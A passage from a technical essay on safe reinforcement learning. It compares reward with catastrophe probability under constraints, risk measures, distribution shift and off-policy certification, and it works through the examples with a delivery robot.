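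Christiano's model avoids part of the objection. A collision with someone who falls off a ladder doesn't count as a catastrophe because it involves no bad decision, so a catastrophe probability of exactly zero is possible. But no finite number of tests can confirm that the probability is zero, so designers must accept a small positive upper bound.

The argument from rational preferences seems right about choices, since anyone who picks a route acts as if M lies in some range. But that doesn't mean testers should report a single score. Readers given R and C can compute S for any M, but they can't recover R and C from S alone. A buyer who saw only S at M = 200 couldn't tell which robot runs people over, because both routes score 0.8.

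### Setting a limit, and the price it implies

Designers who want neither a price nor strict priority can set a limit κ on the catastrophe probability and look for the policy that earns the most reward within it:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version has several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what policies may do, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

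Costs determine which policies are feasible, and rewards rank the feasible ones, as Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In 2020, Szepesvári listed efficient algorithms for the batch version as an open problem. Su and colleagues train their method on logged data, and it stayed within its cost limit in 35 of 38 test tasks. This is good progress, but the limit applies to average cost, and three failures in 38 would be a lot if the cost were a catastrophe.

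For the robot, let κ = 1/10,000. The best policy takes the fast route on one trip in ten (q = 0.1) and earns 0.82. The standard way to find such a policy is to turn the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − κ)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and at the right value it is the penalty for a collision that the limit implies. Doubling κ to 2/10,000 would allow q = 0.2 and raise the reward to 0.84, a gain of 0.02 for an extra 0.0001 of catastrophe probability, so λ = 200. A designer who sets this limit is in effect assigning a collision a penalty of 200, even without specifying one.

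The reward given up per collision prevented, λ, also changes from site to site. Where the fast route's risk is 1/2,000, the same κ implies a λ of 400. A firm that uses one limit everywhere therefore gives up more reward to prevent a collision at some sites than at others. This is a fair criticism of limits, and the remedy is to calculate λ and ask whether it is acceptable.

Paternain and colleagues prove a result that comes close to letting a designer replace each limit with the penalty λ it implies. For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves. This value is never below the reward of the best policy within the limit. For the robot, d(100) = 0.91, d(200) = 0.82 and d(300) = 0.83. The lowest value of d is 0.82, which is also the reward of the best policy within the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest value of d and that reward. They prove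 that the gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses the fact that an agent can mix any two policies to get results anywhere between theirs.

But the right penalty λ does not always lead to the right policy. At λ = 200, every value of q from 0 to 1 gives the same L, so a learner that maximises L might return q = 1, which has ten times the allowed catastrophe probability. At λ = 199 it returns q = 1, and at λ = 201 it returns q = 0, so no fixed penalty singles out q = 0.1. This happens because, as Szepesvári explains, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the best policy under a limit may have to randomise.

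*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a middle region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards is sure to produce such a policy. The researchers instead keep adjusting the weights while the agent acts, giving more weight to a region it has neglected. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements.

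This would work poorly for catastrophes. Adjusting the penalty would require the oracle's judgments during deployment, when Christiano's agent can't get them. Even if the robot could get them, it would become cautious only after running someone over. A long period of caution would then bring the average back within the limit without undoing the harm.

Szepesvári notes that randomising is hard to defend because people will ask who is accountable for a random decision. Randomising can also reverse the designer's preference. With κ = 1/10,000, the designer prefers the slow route to the fast one, but if the robot already takes the slow route on nine trips out of ten, the designer prefers the fast route for the tenth. A trip on the fast route is equally risky for the people there in both cases. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues construct a similar one to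 show that constrained problems do not always fit the reward hypothesis.

A limit of zero removes that reversal, and a fixed penalty can sometimes enforce the limit. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many deterministic policies. Let c be the smallest nonzero catastrophe probability among them. Any penalty greater than 1/c gives every risky policy a negative score, which is worse than the score of any safe one. For the robot, c = 1/1000, so a penalty above 1,000 is guaranteed to be enough, although anything above 200 works. However, designers rarely know c.

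When choices are continuous, there may be no penalty large enough to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the robot can pick any extra speed v between 0 and 1, with reward 0.8 + 0.2v and catastrophe probability v²/1000. For any M above 100, the score R − M·C is highest at v = 100/M. With M = 1,000, the robot chooses v = 0.1 and has a catastrophe probability of one in 100,000. A larger M slows it down further but never to v = 0, because the first bit of extra speed adds reward and almost no risk. The duality theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a policy with a catastrophe probability strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. Designers who want to meet the standard that Christiano set have to impose it directly.

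### What to put the limit on

Most constrained methods limit *expected cost*, but a policy can meet that limit and still risk a catastrophe. Suppose each episode's cost is measured in units of damage, and a cost of 1,000 or more is a catastrophe. The three policies below all have the same expected cost.

| Cost of an episode | Expected cost | Catastrophe probability | Average cost in the worst 1% of episodes | 99th percentile of cost |
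|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 in one episode in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1/1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 in one episode in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1/10,000 | 100 | 0 |

A limit of 1 on expected cost would accept all three policies, although only the one with the steady small cost never causes a catastrophe. A tester who ranked them by 99th-percentile cost would put that policy last.

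Counting each catastrophe as a cost of 1 brings expected cost much closer to catastrophe probability, but the two still differ if one episode can contain several catastrophes. A policy that hits two people in one of every 1,000 episodes has the same expected count as a policy that hits one person in two of every 1,000, but half the catastrophe probability. The expected count is never lower than the probability, so limiting the count also limits the probability, though sometimes more strictly than necessary. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) instead seeks a policy that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, using an easier, relaxed problem with an almost zero duality gap.

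The average over the worst 1% of episodes is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) defines as the mean of the worst α-portion of outcomes. CVaR detects rare disasters that a percentile misses, and it suits harms that vary in severity. But it is 100 for both risky policies in the table, though one causes ten times as many catastrophes as the other.

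CVaR adds nothing for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. The average of c(τ) over the worst share α of episodes is C/α, or 1 if C is larger than α, so a CVaR limit below 1 is just a rescaled limit on C. Applying CVaR to the robot's reward would be useless, because every fast trip earns 1.0, including the worst 1%. Designers would first have to subtract a penalty for collisions. A learner that maximised CVaR at the 1% level would then abandon the fast route at any penalty above 2, because the worst 1% of trips contains all the collisions. A learner that maximised the plain average would abandon it only at penalties above 200. With CVaR, designers would still have to choose the penalty, and they would have to choose α as well.

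CVaR can also be inconsistent within an episode. Rigter and colleagues warn that when it is applied to the episode's total reward, an action that counts as less risky at one moment may not at another. They use a version that applies the measure afresh at every step.

Scoring actions by the average of their worst 10% of predictions is also a way to deal with a lack of data. In a one-step example with a set of models trained on the same log, the action with the best predicted average lies outside the logged data, where the models disagree. Of the actions inside the data, the one with the best average has widely varying results. A third action scores best on the worst-10% average because it is well covered by the data and has steadier results. The same calculation therefore penalises both unfavourable randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the environment.

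Other criteria separate these two and apply only to ignorance about the environment. They start from a set of plausible environments, each with a probability based on the data. The *percentile criterion* ignores a stated share of the worst environments and judges a policy by its worst result in the rest. Suppose that, given the data, there is a 97% chance that the fast route is harmless and a 3% chance that one trip in ten ends in a collision. If the criterion ignores the worst 5%, it treats the fast route's catastrophe probability as 0 and the fleet can use the route. But if the 3% case is true, 10,000 trips will cause about 1,000 collisions.

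A *soft-robust criterion* is a weighted average of two numbers: the average over all plausible environments and the average over the worst of them. Here the catastrophe probability averages 0.3% over all environments and 6% over the worst 5%. Equal weights give 3.15%, far above any limit a designer would set for the robot. Choosing equal weights is a judgement call, like choosing M, but the 3% case would have counted with any positive weights.

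## How a change of conditions affects each measure

The percentile and soft-robust criteria deal with uncertainty about one fixed environment. Conditions can also differ between training and test episodes (*distribution shift*), and then even perfect knowledge of the training conditions is not enough. A shift can have a negligible effect on the reward and still make a catastrophe thousands of times more likely.

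### Changes in the policy and changes in the environment

A shift can change a transcript's probability by changing the factors for the starting state (d), the agent's choices (π) or the environment's responses (T).

Learning changes the π factors, as when the robot switches from taking the fast route on 1% of trips to taking it on all of them. Levine and colleagues also point to maximising itself as a subtler cause. A learner picks the actions with the highest estimated value, and some of those estimates are high only because there is little data on the action.

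The environment can change too. Suppose a canteen opens beside the fast route and the collision risk there rises from 1/1000 to 1/100. A robot that behaves as before now has ten times its old catastrophe probability.

To compare the two cases, divide a transcript's probability under test conditions by its probability in training. The result is the *density ratio*:

w(τ) = d′(s₀)/d(s₀) · π′(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀) · T′(s₁|s₀, a₀)/T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · …

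where the primes mark test conditions. If only the policy has changed, the d and T fractions all equal 1, and a designer who knows both policies can calculate w. For a robot that now always takes the fast route, w is 1/0.01 = 100 for a fast trip and 0 for a slow one. If the environment has changed, the designer doesn't know T′, and the old log can't supply it. The designer then has to collect data under the new conditions or assume some limit on how much they have changed.

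Changes in the environment and changes in the policy also have different remedies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. For changes in the environment, designers can plan for the worst environment in some set, or train in simulators that vary at random. For changes in the policy, offline methods penalise actions that are missing from the log. That penalty would not help with the canteen, because a robot with a million logged fast trips from before the canteen opened would pass any check for unfamiliar actions.

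### The same shift, two very different results

The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. When the robot switches to the fast route, the total variation is 0.99, because fast trips go from 1% of episodes to 100%. The next example is a much smaller shift, with a total variation of 0.01.

A catastrophe is an event, so its probability can rise by at most 0.01. The same limit holds for the reward. For any level t between 0 and 1, "the episode earns more than t" is also an event, and the average reward is the area under the probabilities of these events:

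R = ∫₀¹ P(r > t) dt

Each probability changes by at most 0.01 and t covers a range of length 1, so R changes by at most 0.01.

A reward of 0.80 can therefore fall only to 0.79, but a catastrophe probability of one in a million can rise to 0.010001, or about one in a hundred, about ten thousand times as high.

For example, suppose the robot trained only in clear weather and 1% of test days are foggy. Its sensors fail in fog, and it hits someone on every foggy trip. If it always takes the slow route and earns nothing on foggy trips, its test-time reward falls from 0.8 to 0.792. Anyone tracking only the reward would probably mistake this drop for normal variation.

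Both numbers have moved by about the same amount, but a designer may be able to accept only the change in reward. A designer who is happy with a reward of 0.80 will be happy with 0.79, but one who needs a catastrophe probability of one in a million can't use an agent with a probability of one in a hundred. A bound on total variation limits absolute changes, but keeping a very small probability small requires a limit on relative changes.

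To keep the catastrophe probability below two in a million, designers would need a much smaller total variation, at most one in a million. But ruling out a new kind of episode that makes up one in a million test episodes takes about three million test episodes (for 95% confidence), and a tester with that many could count the catastrophes directly.

Combining reward R and catastrophe probability C into a single score, R − M·C, amplifies the effect of a change in conditions. With a penalty of M = 1,000 per catastrophe, a change of 0.01 in total variation can lower the score by up to 10.01, even though the highest possible score is 1.

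### Limiting the density ratio

Suppose instead that no episode is more than B times likelier under test conditions than in training. The test catastrophe probability is the training average of c(τ)·w(τ), and w is never above B, so

C_test ≤ B · C_train

With B = 2, a catastrophe probability of one in a million can rise to at most two in a million. The robot's switch to the fast route reaches the limit exactly, because the density ratio is at most 100 and the catastrophe probability rises a hundredfold.

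The same limit protects the reward less well. If the reward averages 0.80 in training, the shortfall 1 − r averages 0.2, and with B = 2 it can double to 0.4, which lowers the average reward to 0.60. This happens, for instance, if 80% of training episodes earn 1 and the rest earn 0, and the test conditions double the share that earn 0.

A limit on the density ratio also requires coverage. If the training data contain no foggy days, the ratio for a foggy episode is infinite, so no limit B exists.

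Even with some data from every condition, B may not exist. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer may be worried about early failures in particular, but very few batteries failed early, so the data give little information about how quickly the probability of failure falls as time approaches zero. If it falls more slowly than in the fitted model, the ratio of true to modelled probability grows without limit near time zero.

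### Limiting an average of the ratio

If designers can't limit the largest density ratio, they may still be able to limit an average of its powers. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives for any α above 1

C_test ≤ (E[w^α])^(1/α) · C_train^(1 − 1/α)

where E is the average over training episodes. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, prove an equivalent bound and choose whichever α makes it tightest. (The *Rényi divergence* of order α is the logarithm of E[w^α] divided by α(α − 1).) As α grows, the bound approaches B·C_train, which they describe as much cruder than the version with the best α.

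If α = 2 and the average squared ratio is 2, a catastrophe probability of one in a million can rise to at most √(2 × 10⁻⁶), or about one in 700. If the average fourth power is also no more than 2, the limit drops to about one in 27,000. Bounding higher powers helps because they are more sensitive to the few episodes whose probability has risen most.

For α = 2, a slightly sharper bound also covers the reward. The average of any quantity changes by at most the standard deviation of that quantity times the standard deviation of w. If the square of the ratio w averages 2, w has a standard deviation of 1. The catastrophe indicator c has a standard deviation of about 0.001, and a reward averaging 0.80 has a standard deviation of at most 0.4.

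| What the designers know about the shift | Test-time reward, if 0.80 in training | Catastrophe probability, if 1 in 1,000,000 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation is at most 0.01 | At least 0.79 | At most about 1 in 100 |
| Average squared density ratio is at most 2 | At least 0.40 | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
| Density ratio is never above 2 | At least 0.60 | At most 1 in 500,000 |

The two worst cases in the middle row come from different shifts. A shift lowers the reward to 0.40 only if it makes low-reward episodes in general much more common. The catastrophe probability rises to 1 in 1,000 if a shift makes catastrophic episodes a thousand times more likely, even if it barely changes how often other episodes occur, and the reward would then change by at most about 0.001.

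Many analyses of distribution shift use *relative entropy*, the average of log w over the test episodes. Birrell and colleagues explain that this average is enough to bound ordinary quantities, but that bounding the probabilities of rare events requires control over all the moments of log w. For example, if the relative entropy is 0.01, the reward can fall by at most about 0.07, but a catastrophe probability of one in a million can rise to about one in 640.

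Any of these bounds can also become useless. According to Dupuis and colleagues, their bound allows a catastrophe probability of 1 once the relative entropy exceeds −ln C_train, which is about 13.8 for an event with probability one in a million. A shift of that size could make every test episode catastrophic.

Designers can apply the same mathematics to a simulator. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) suggests replacing a true model that is too hard to evaluate with the closest model that can be evaluated, and using that model to bound the rare-event probability. A car maker could calculate the crash probability in the simulator and add an allowance for the Rényi divergence between the simulator and real streets. It would still have to decide how large that divergence might be. Birrell and colleagues treat this as a modelling choice and the resulting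 bound as a stress test.

Dupuis and colleagues give a tighter bound for very small changes in one setting of the environment, such as the grip of the road. The standard (Cramér–Rao) bound on the relative change in an event's probability per unit of the setting grows as 1/√C, where C is that probability, while theirs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/C. Suppose a catastrophe has probability one in a million, the log-probability of an episode rises by at most 1 per unit of the setting, and the average squared rate of change is 1. The standard bound is then 1,000, and theirs is about 19. If the setting changes by 0.001, their bound limits the rise in catastrophe probability to roughly 2%, while the standard bound would let the probability nearly triple.

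### Longer episodes

An episode's density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences between the policies compound. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first. The ratio is 2 at each step and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, for the whole episode, so the behaviour policy would produce the target policy's actions only about once in a million episodes. If the catastrophe probability in the log was one in a million, the bound B·C_train is above 1 and doesn't limit the catastrophe probability under the target policy.

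To keep the ratio below 2 over 20 steps, the designer has to keep it below about 1.035 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the per-step limit is about 1.0007. This is a serious problem for estimators that weight logged episodes by w, and a reason to train policies that stay close to the behaviour policy.

Total variation grows more slowly. If two policies differ by 0.01 at each step, the total variation over 20 steps is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, which is still far too large to guarantee a small catastrophe probability.

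The product can also be much too pessimistic. As long as every catastrophic test episode could also occur in training, there is an exact formula:

C_test = C_train · (average of w over the catastrophic training episodes)

The change in catastrophe probability depends only on the average ratio in catastrophic episodes. Suppose the 20 coin tosses decide whether the robot rings or knocks at 20 doors, and this has no effect on collisions. The largest ratio is still about a million, but the average ratio in catastrophic episodes is 1, so the catastrophe probability doesn't change. A designer who knows which choices affect safety can ignore the rest, but the bound can't be used to identify those choices.

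### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Long episodes are a problem even for a learner with unusually good data. Levine and colleagues consider a learner trained to imitate a log that gives the best action for every state in it. On states like those in the log, the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε. The best upper bound they can give on its mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε, rather than the Hε one might expect.

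The extra factor of H arises because one mistake can lead to many more. The learner has about H chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, so it makes one with probability roughly Hε. That mistake can take it into a state unlike any in the log, where the error rate ε no longer applies. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which adds up to H more mistakes.

If the learner can run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε, because the error rate then applies to the states the policy visits. A learner that has only a fixed log can't get this feedback.

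These results are in terms of mistakes, but an example can show what they mean for reward and catastrophe probability. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, ε is 1/1000, each mistake lowers reward by 0.01, and a catastrophe happens only after three mistakes in a row. With a fixed log, in the worst case, the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It then makes 4.9 mistakes per episode on average and loses about 0.05 in reward. Its catastrophe probability is about 9%, the chance that the first mistake comes early enough for two more to follow. With the extra data, it makes 0.1 mistakes per episode on average and loses 0.001 in reward. If those mistakes are independent, its catastrophe probability is about one in ten million.

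The reward differs by 0.05 and the catastrophe probability by a factor of nearly a million. Engineers often rely on several things having to go wrong before anyone gets hurt, but this protection disappears if the first mistake makes the others certain. If a single mistake were enough for a catastrophe, the extra data would barely help, because the probability would be about Hε in both cases.

### Gridworlds and CoinRun

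The calculations above are worst cases, and an agent may do much better if it has learned something general about danger. In an early test of this, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of environments, tested them on new ones, and counted solved episodes separately from episodes that ended in catastrophe. Both counts are needed because an agent that does nothing avoids every catastrophe but also solves no episodes.

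The first environments were gridworlds, in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Standard deep reinforcement learning agents did not reliably avoid the lava on new grids, even after performing nearly optimally on 1,000 training grids.

The researchers tried two simple changes. One was an *ensemble*, a set of networks that each estimate the value of every action. Their estimates tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, and combining them makes the agent less likely to act on one network's error. The other was a *blocking classifier*, a separate network that learns to recognise dangerous actions and blocks them. Both changes made catastrophes much rarer on new grids but did not eliminate them.

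*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), the longer version of the paper, adds experiments in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels where the character has to reach a coin while avoiding hazards. The researchers trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun.

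One likely reason is that the fatal move in CoinRun can come several steps before the catastrophe. In the gridworld, the agent is always one step away from the lava when it makes its fatal move, so a classifier only has to judge that move. A CoinRun character that jumps at the wrong moment may land on a hazard whatever it does in mid-air, which means it is already in a dead-end state. Blocking only the last action before the collision is then too late. To block the jump, the classifier has to predict where the character will land on a level it has never seen.

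Tao and colleagues deal with delayed failures by assuming that an agent in a dead-end state will violate a safety limit within some fixed number of steps. A planner that looks at least that far ahead can avoid dead-end states as well as immediate violations. But its predictions have to be right for all of those steps, which is hard to ensure in new environments.

The CoinRun ensemble's uncertainty still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps, and so whether the agent should ask a human to intervene. Asking for help would work for a car that can stop and wait, but not for a character already in mid-air. Christiano's model does not allow such requests, because nobody can consult the oracle during deployment.

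The density-ratio bound would not have predicted any of this. A new grid has probability zero among the 1,000 training grids, so its density ratio is infinite. But if the same generator produces the training and new grids, they have the same underlying distribution, and the agent fails because it did not learn enough from 1,000 samples. Designers can detect this failure by testing the agent on grids held out of training.

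### More recent tests

An unseen environment can fall inside or outside the range of the training environments. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests both cases. For simulated walking robots, the researchers held back some target speeds from the training range. In other tasks, they trained agents with obstacles and goals near the centre and tested them on layouts outside that distribution. They regard the held-back speeds as the easier test.

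Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety constraints in training often violated them on unseen patients. The researchers then added a *shield*, which uses a learned model of the patient to filter out unsafe actions at test time. For two of the strongest algorithms, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% and lowered a clinical risk index. These results suggest that the two measures need not conflict, although the shield's model could be wrong about an unusual patient.

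A safety advantage can also shrink in new conditions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots on one type of obstacle layout and tests them on another, in which the obstacles are farther from the target but still in the robot's path. On the first type, its robots completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for a rival method, SafeVLA. On the second type, the rates were 49.62% and 49.50%. *SafeDojo* presents this as evidence that its safety signals transfer, but its advantage over SafeVLA fell from 8.25 percentage points to 0.12. The collision-free success rate also mixes the two measures, because a robot that drops a cup and one that hits an obstacle both count as failures.

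It can be hard to make sure that a test environment is new. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a driving simulator to test an agent that gets extra training signals from a vision–language model, which scores images against descriptions such as an imminent crash. In June, they reported that the method cut the catastrophe rate from 41% to 26% on held-out scenarios of medium difficulty. They defined a catastrophe as an accumulated cost of more than four times the budget, which is a looser definition than Christiano's.

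Their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), undercuts that claim. The simulator maps every evaluation seed (the number that selects a scenario) back into the training pool, so the scenarios were not new. In the September tests, the method made no detectable difference to the catastrophe rate at medium difficulty (28.0%, against 26.0% for the standard algorithm), although its average return was better. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest setting and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest.

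Some of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from agents that do less, since a car that barely moves rarely hits anything. Tetteh and Fleming found that 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost but a return below 20, against 5.2% for the standard algorithm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) makes such inaction easier to spot by counting timeouts separately from successes and collisions. Its simulated cars approach a crossing where something blocks their view of pedestrians, and each setup runs for 100 episodes. The best version of one algorithm had a collision rate close to zero when the view was partly blocked, but even no collisions in 100 episodes would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

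## Bounding both measures from logged episodes

Testers can send a simulated car over the same crossing 100 times, but nobody would try an untested treatment policy on 100 patients to measure its death rate. *Off-policy evaluation* predicts a target policy's results from episodes that a different policy produced. Suppose the target policy always takes the fast route and nobody may run it. The only evidence is the robot's log of 10,000 trips, of which 100 were fast and none ended in a catastrophe.

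### Reweighting the log

Fast trips make up 1% of the log but would make up all of the target policy's trips, so each logged fast trip has to stand for 100. *Importance sampling* applies this correction to any log:

1. For each logged episode, calculate its density ratio w from the two policies' action probabilities. For the robot, w is 100 for a fast trip and 0 for a slow one.
2. Multiply the episode's reward r by w, and do the same with its catastrophe label c.
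3. Average the results over all n logged episodes, including those with a weight of 0.

In symbols:

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(τᵢ)·r(τᵢ)  and  Ĉ = (1/n) · Σ w(τᵢ)·c(τᵢ)

Both estimates are correct on average. The probability that an episode appears in the log is its probability under the behaviour policy, and multiplying this by w gives its probability under the target policy.

For the robot, the reward estimate is 100 × 100 × 1.0 / 10,000 = 1.0, which is correct, though partly by luck. The number of fast trips in such a log varies by about ten either way, and 110 fast trips would have given an estimate of 1.1, more than any policy can earn. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For the robot, it gives the plain average over the fast trips.

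The catastrophe estimate is 0, as it would be for about 90.5% of such logs. A log with one catastrophe would give an estimate of 100/10,000 = 0.01, ten times the true probability of 1/1000. The estimates average 0.001 over many logs, but no single log can produce that value.

The method requires labelled catastrophes and the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. It also requires coverage, because reweighting cannot correct for an action that never appears in the log.

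Labels take work, so designers may have only a few. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask a labeller whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over a cost budget. From the answers they try to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the episodes they select for training are unsafe. They succeeded on four of 15 simulated robot tasks, and the procedure produced no certificate on the others. In separate measurements, policies trained on the selected episodes stayed within the cost budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the certificate covers only the training set.

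A random sample of 200 of the robot's trips would include only about two fast ones, so a reviewer evaluating the always-fast policy should label the fast trips first.

### A lower bound on reward

An estimate is of little use without a margin of error. For n independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed mean, with probability at least 1 − δ. All fast trips have the same weight, so the 100 of them are an ordinary sample from the target policy. With δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.14, so the fast route's mean reward is at least 0.86. For the slow route, with 9,900 trips, the interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.81. A hundred trips are therefore enough to establish that the fast route earns more.

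In most logs the weights vary from episode to episode, which calls for a different bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum expected reward and an error probability δ. Their algorithm proposes a new policy only if a lower bound on the policy's reward clears the minimum, and otherwise it reports that it has found no solution. To calculate the bound, they replace each weighted reward w·r by a cap k wherever it exceeds k. With m as the average of the capped values and s² as their variance, the bound is

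m − √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7k·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

For the robot, with k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.64. That is well below 0.86, because the formula treats the number of fast trips in the log as a further source of error.

Thomas and colleagues compare this bound with two approximate ones. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve. A bootstrap estimates the spread of the average by drawing repeatedly from the observed values. They calculated 95% lower bounds for samples from a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials at each sample size from 20 to 2,000. The capped bound was never wrong, so it was looser than necessary. The t-test was also too cautious for small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. They note that medical researchers commonly use the bootstrap.

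All these guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same. When Thomas and colleagues call a policy "safe", they mean that its *average* reward is probably above the minimum, so the always-fast policy would easily pass with a minimum of 0.6.

### An upper bound on catastrophe probability

Catastrophe probability is also an average, of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, but the approximate methods, the t-test and the bootstrap, fail badly on it. If a log contains no catastrophes, every weighted label is 0 and their variance is 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly 0. The bootstrap gives the same bound because it resamples only zeros. About 90% of the robot's possible logs contain no catastrophe, so a bound that is supposed to be wrong 5% of the time would be wrong about 90% of the time.

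An exact calculation works instead. If the fast route's catastrophe probability were p, the chance of 100 trips without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.0295, so with 95% confidence the probability is at most about 3%. For the slow route's 9,900 trips, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.03%. In general, n trips without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

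A designer with a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes therefore can't certify any policy from this log. Certifying even the perfectly safe policy would take about 30,000 harmless slow trips. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million harmless trips by the policy being certified. Since the behaviour policy takes the fast route on only 1% of trips, a log would need about 300 million trips to include 3 million fast ones, and about 3,000 of those fast trips would end in a collision.

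Two features of importance sampling are harmless for a lower bound on reward but dangerous for an upper bound on catastrophe probability. One is capping large values, which can only reduce the average. A lower bound therefore stays valid, but an upper bound may end up too low. If an analyst capped the robot's weighted labels at 10, a logged catastrophe would add 0.001 to the estimate instead of 0.01, and the estimate would average a tenth of the true probability.

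The other is missing coverage. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates a policy's reward if the policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took. If the log held no fast trips, both estimates for the always-fast policy would be 0. The reward estimate would put a designer off the policy, but the catastrophe estimate would make it look perfectly safe.

Designers can guard against this by counting harmless episodes instead. They calculate a lower bound on the probability that an episode is harmless and subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the catastrophe probability. If the log contains no fast trips, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, which is the tightest bound such a log can support. When coverage is good, however, this method gives a much looser bound than counting catastrophes does. The table gives four 95% upper bounds on the always-fast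 policy's catastrophe probability, all from the original log.

| Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Exact count over the 100 fast trips | 3.0% |
| Formula for varying weights, applied to catastrophes | 8.6% |
| Hoeffding's inequality over the 100 fast trips | 12% |
| Formula for varying weights, applied to harmless episodes | 36% |

The second and fourth rows use the reward formula, with the signs reversed in the second row to give an upper bound. For catastrophes, the first two terms are 0, so only the last remains. For harmless episodes, the inputs are the same as in the reward calculation, and the result is 1 − 0.64.

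Searching for a policy adds another source of error. Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, each with error probability δ, the chance of wrongly approving one can be as high as 2δ. They therefore use a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and test only that candidate on the rest. Another option is to use all the data for every candidate and make each test stricter. If 20 routes each had 100 harmless trips, a bound that held for all of them at once would be about 6% instead of 3%. The increase is modest because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

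### What a log has to record about failures

The gap between 8.6% and 36% grows as failures become rarer. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, work out how fast. They study single decisions, such as which language model should answer a request, where a failure means that the answer costs more than a set budget. An operator wants to certify that a policy's failure rate is at most u. There are K candidate policies, no weight exceeds W, and the safe policy's true failure rate is below u by a margin γ. For a particular family of problems, the number of logged requests needed is proportional to

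W · u · log(K/δ) / γ²

if the operator has the full log, and to

W · (1 − u) · log(K/δ) / γ²

if the operator has kept only the weighted records of successes. The second figure is larger by a factor of (1 − u)/u. That factor is 99 for a permitted failure rate of 1% and about a million for a rate of one in a million.

Two actions are enough to show why. In a record of weighted successes, every failure is a 0, whichever action caused it. An operator can therefore count the failures but has to infer which action caused them from slight differences between two large numbers of successes. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that no method of processing the same records can avoid this disadvantage for this family of problems. But the operator can recover the bound based on failures by subtraction after storing only two more numbers for each candidate, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares.

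The test used RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with answers from five language models. The behaviour policy chose models uniformly at random. The table shows how many logged requests it took to certify a policy 90% of the time.

| Permitted failure rate | Bound from failures | Bound from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
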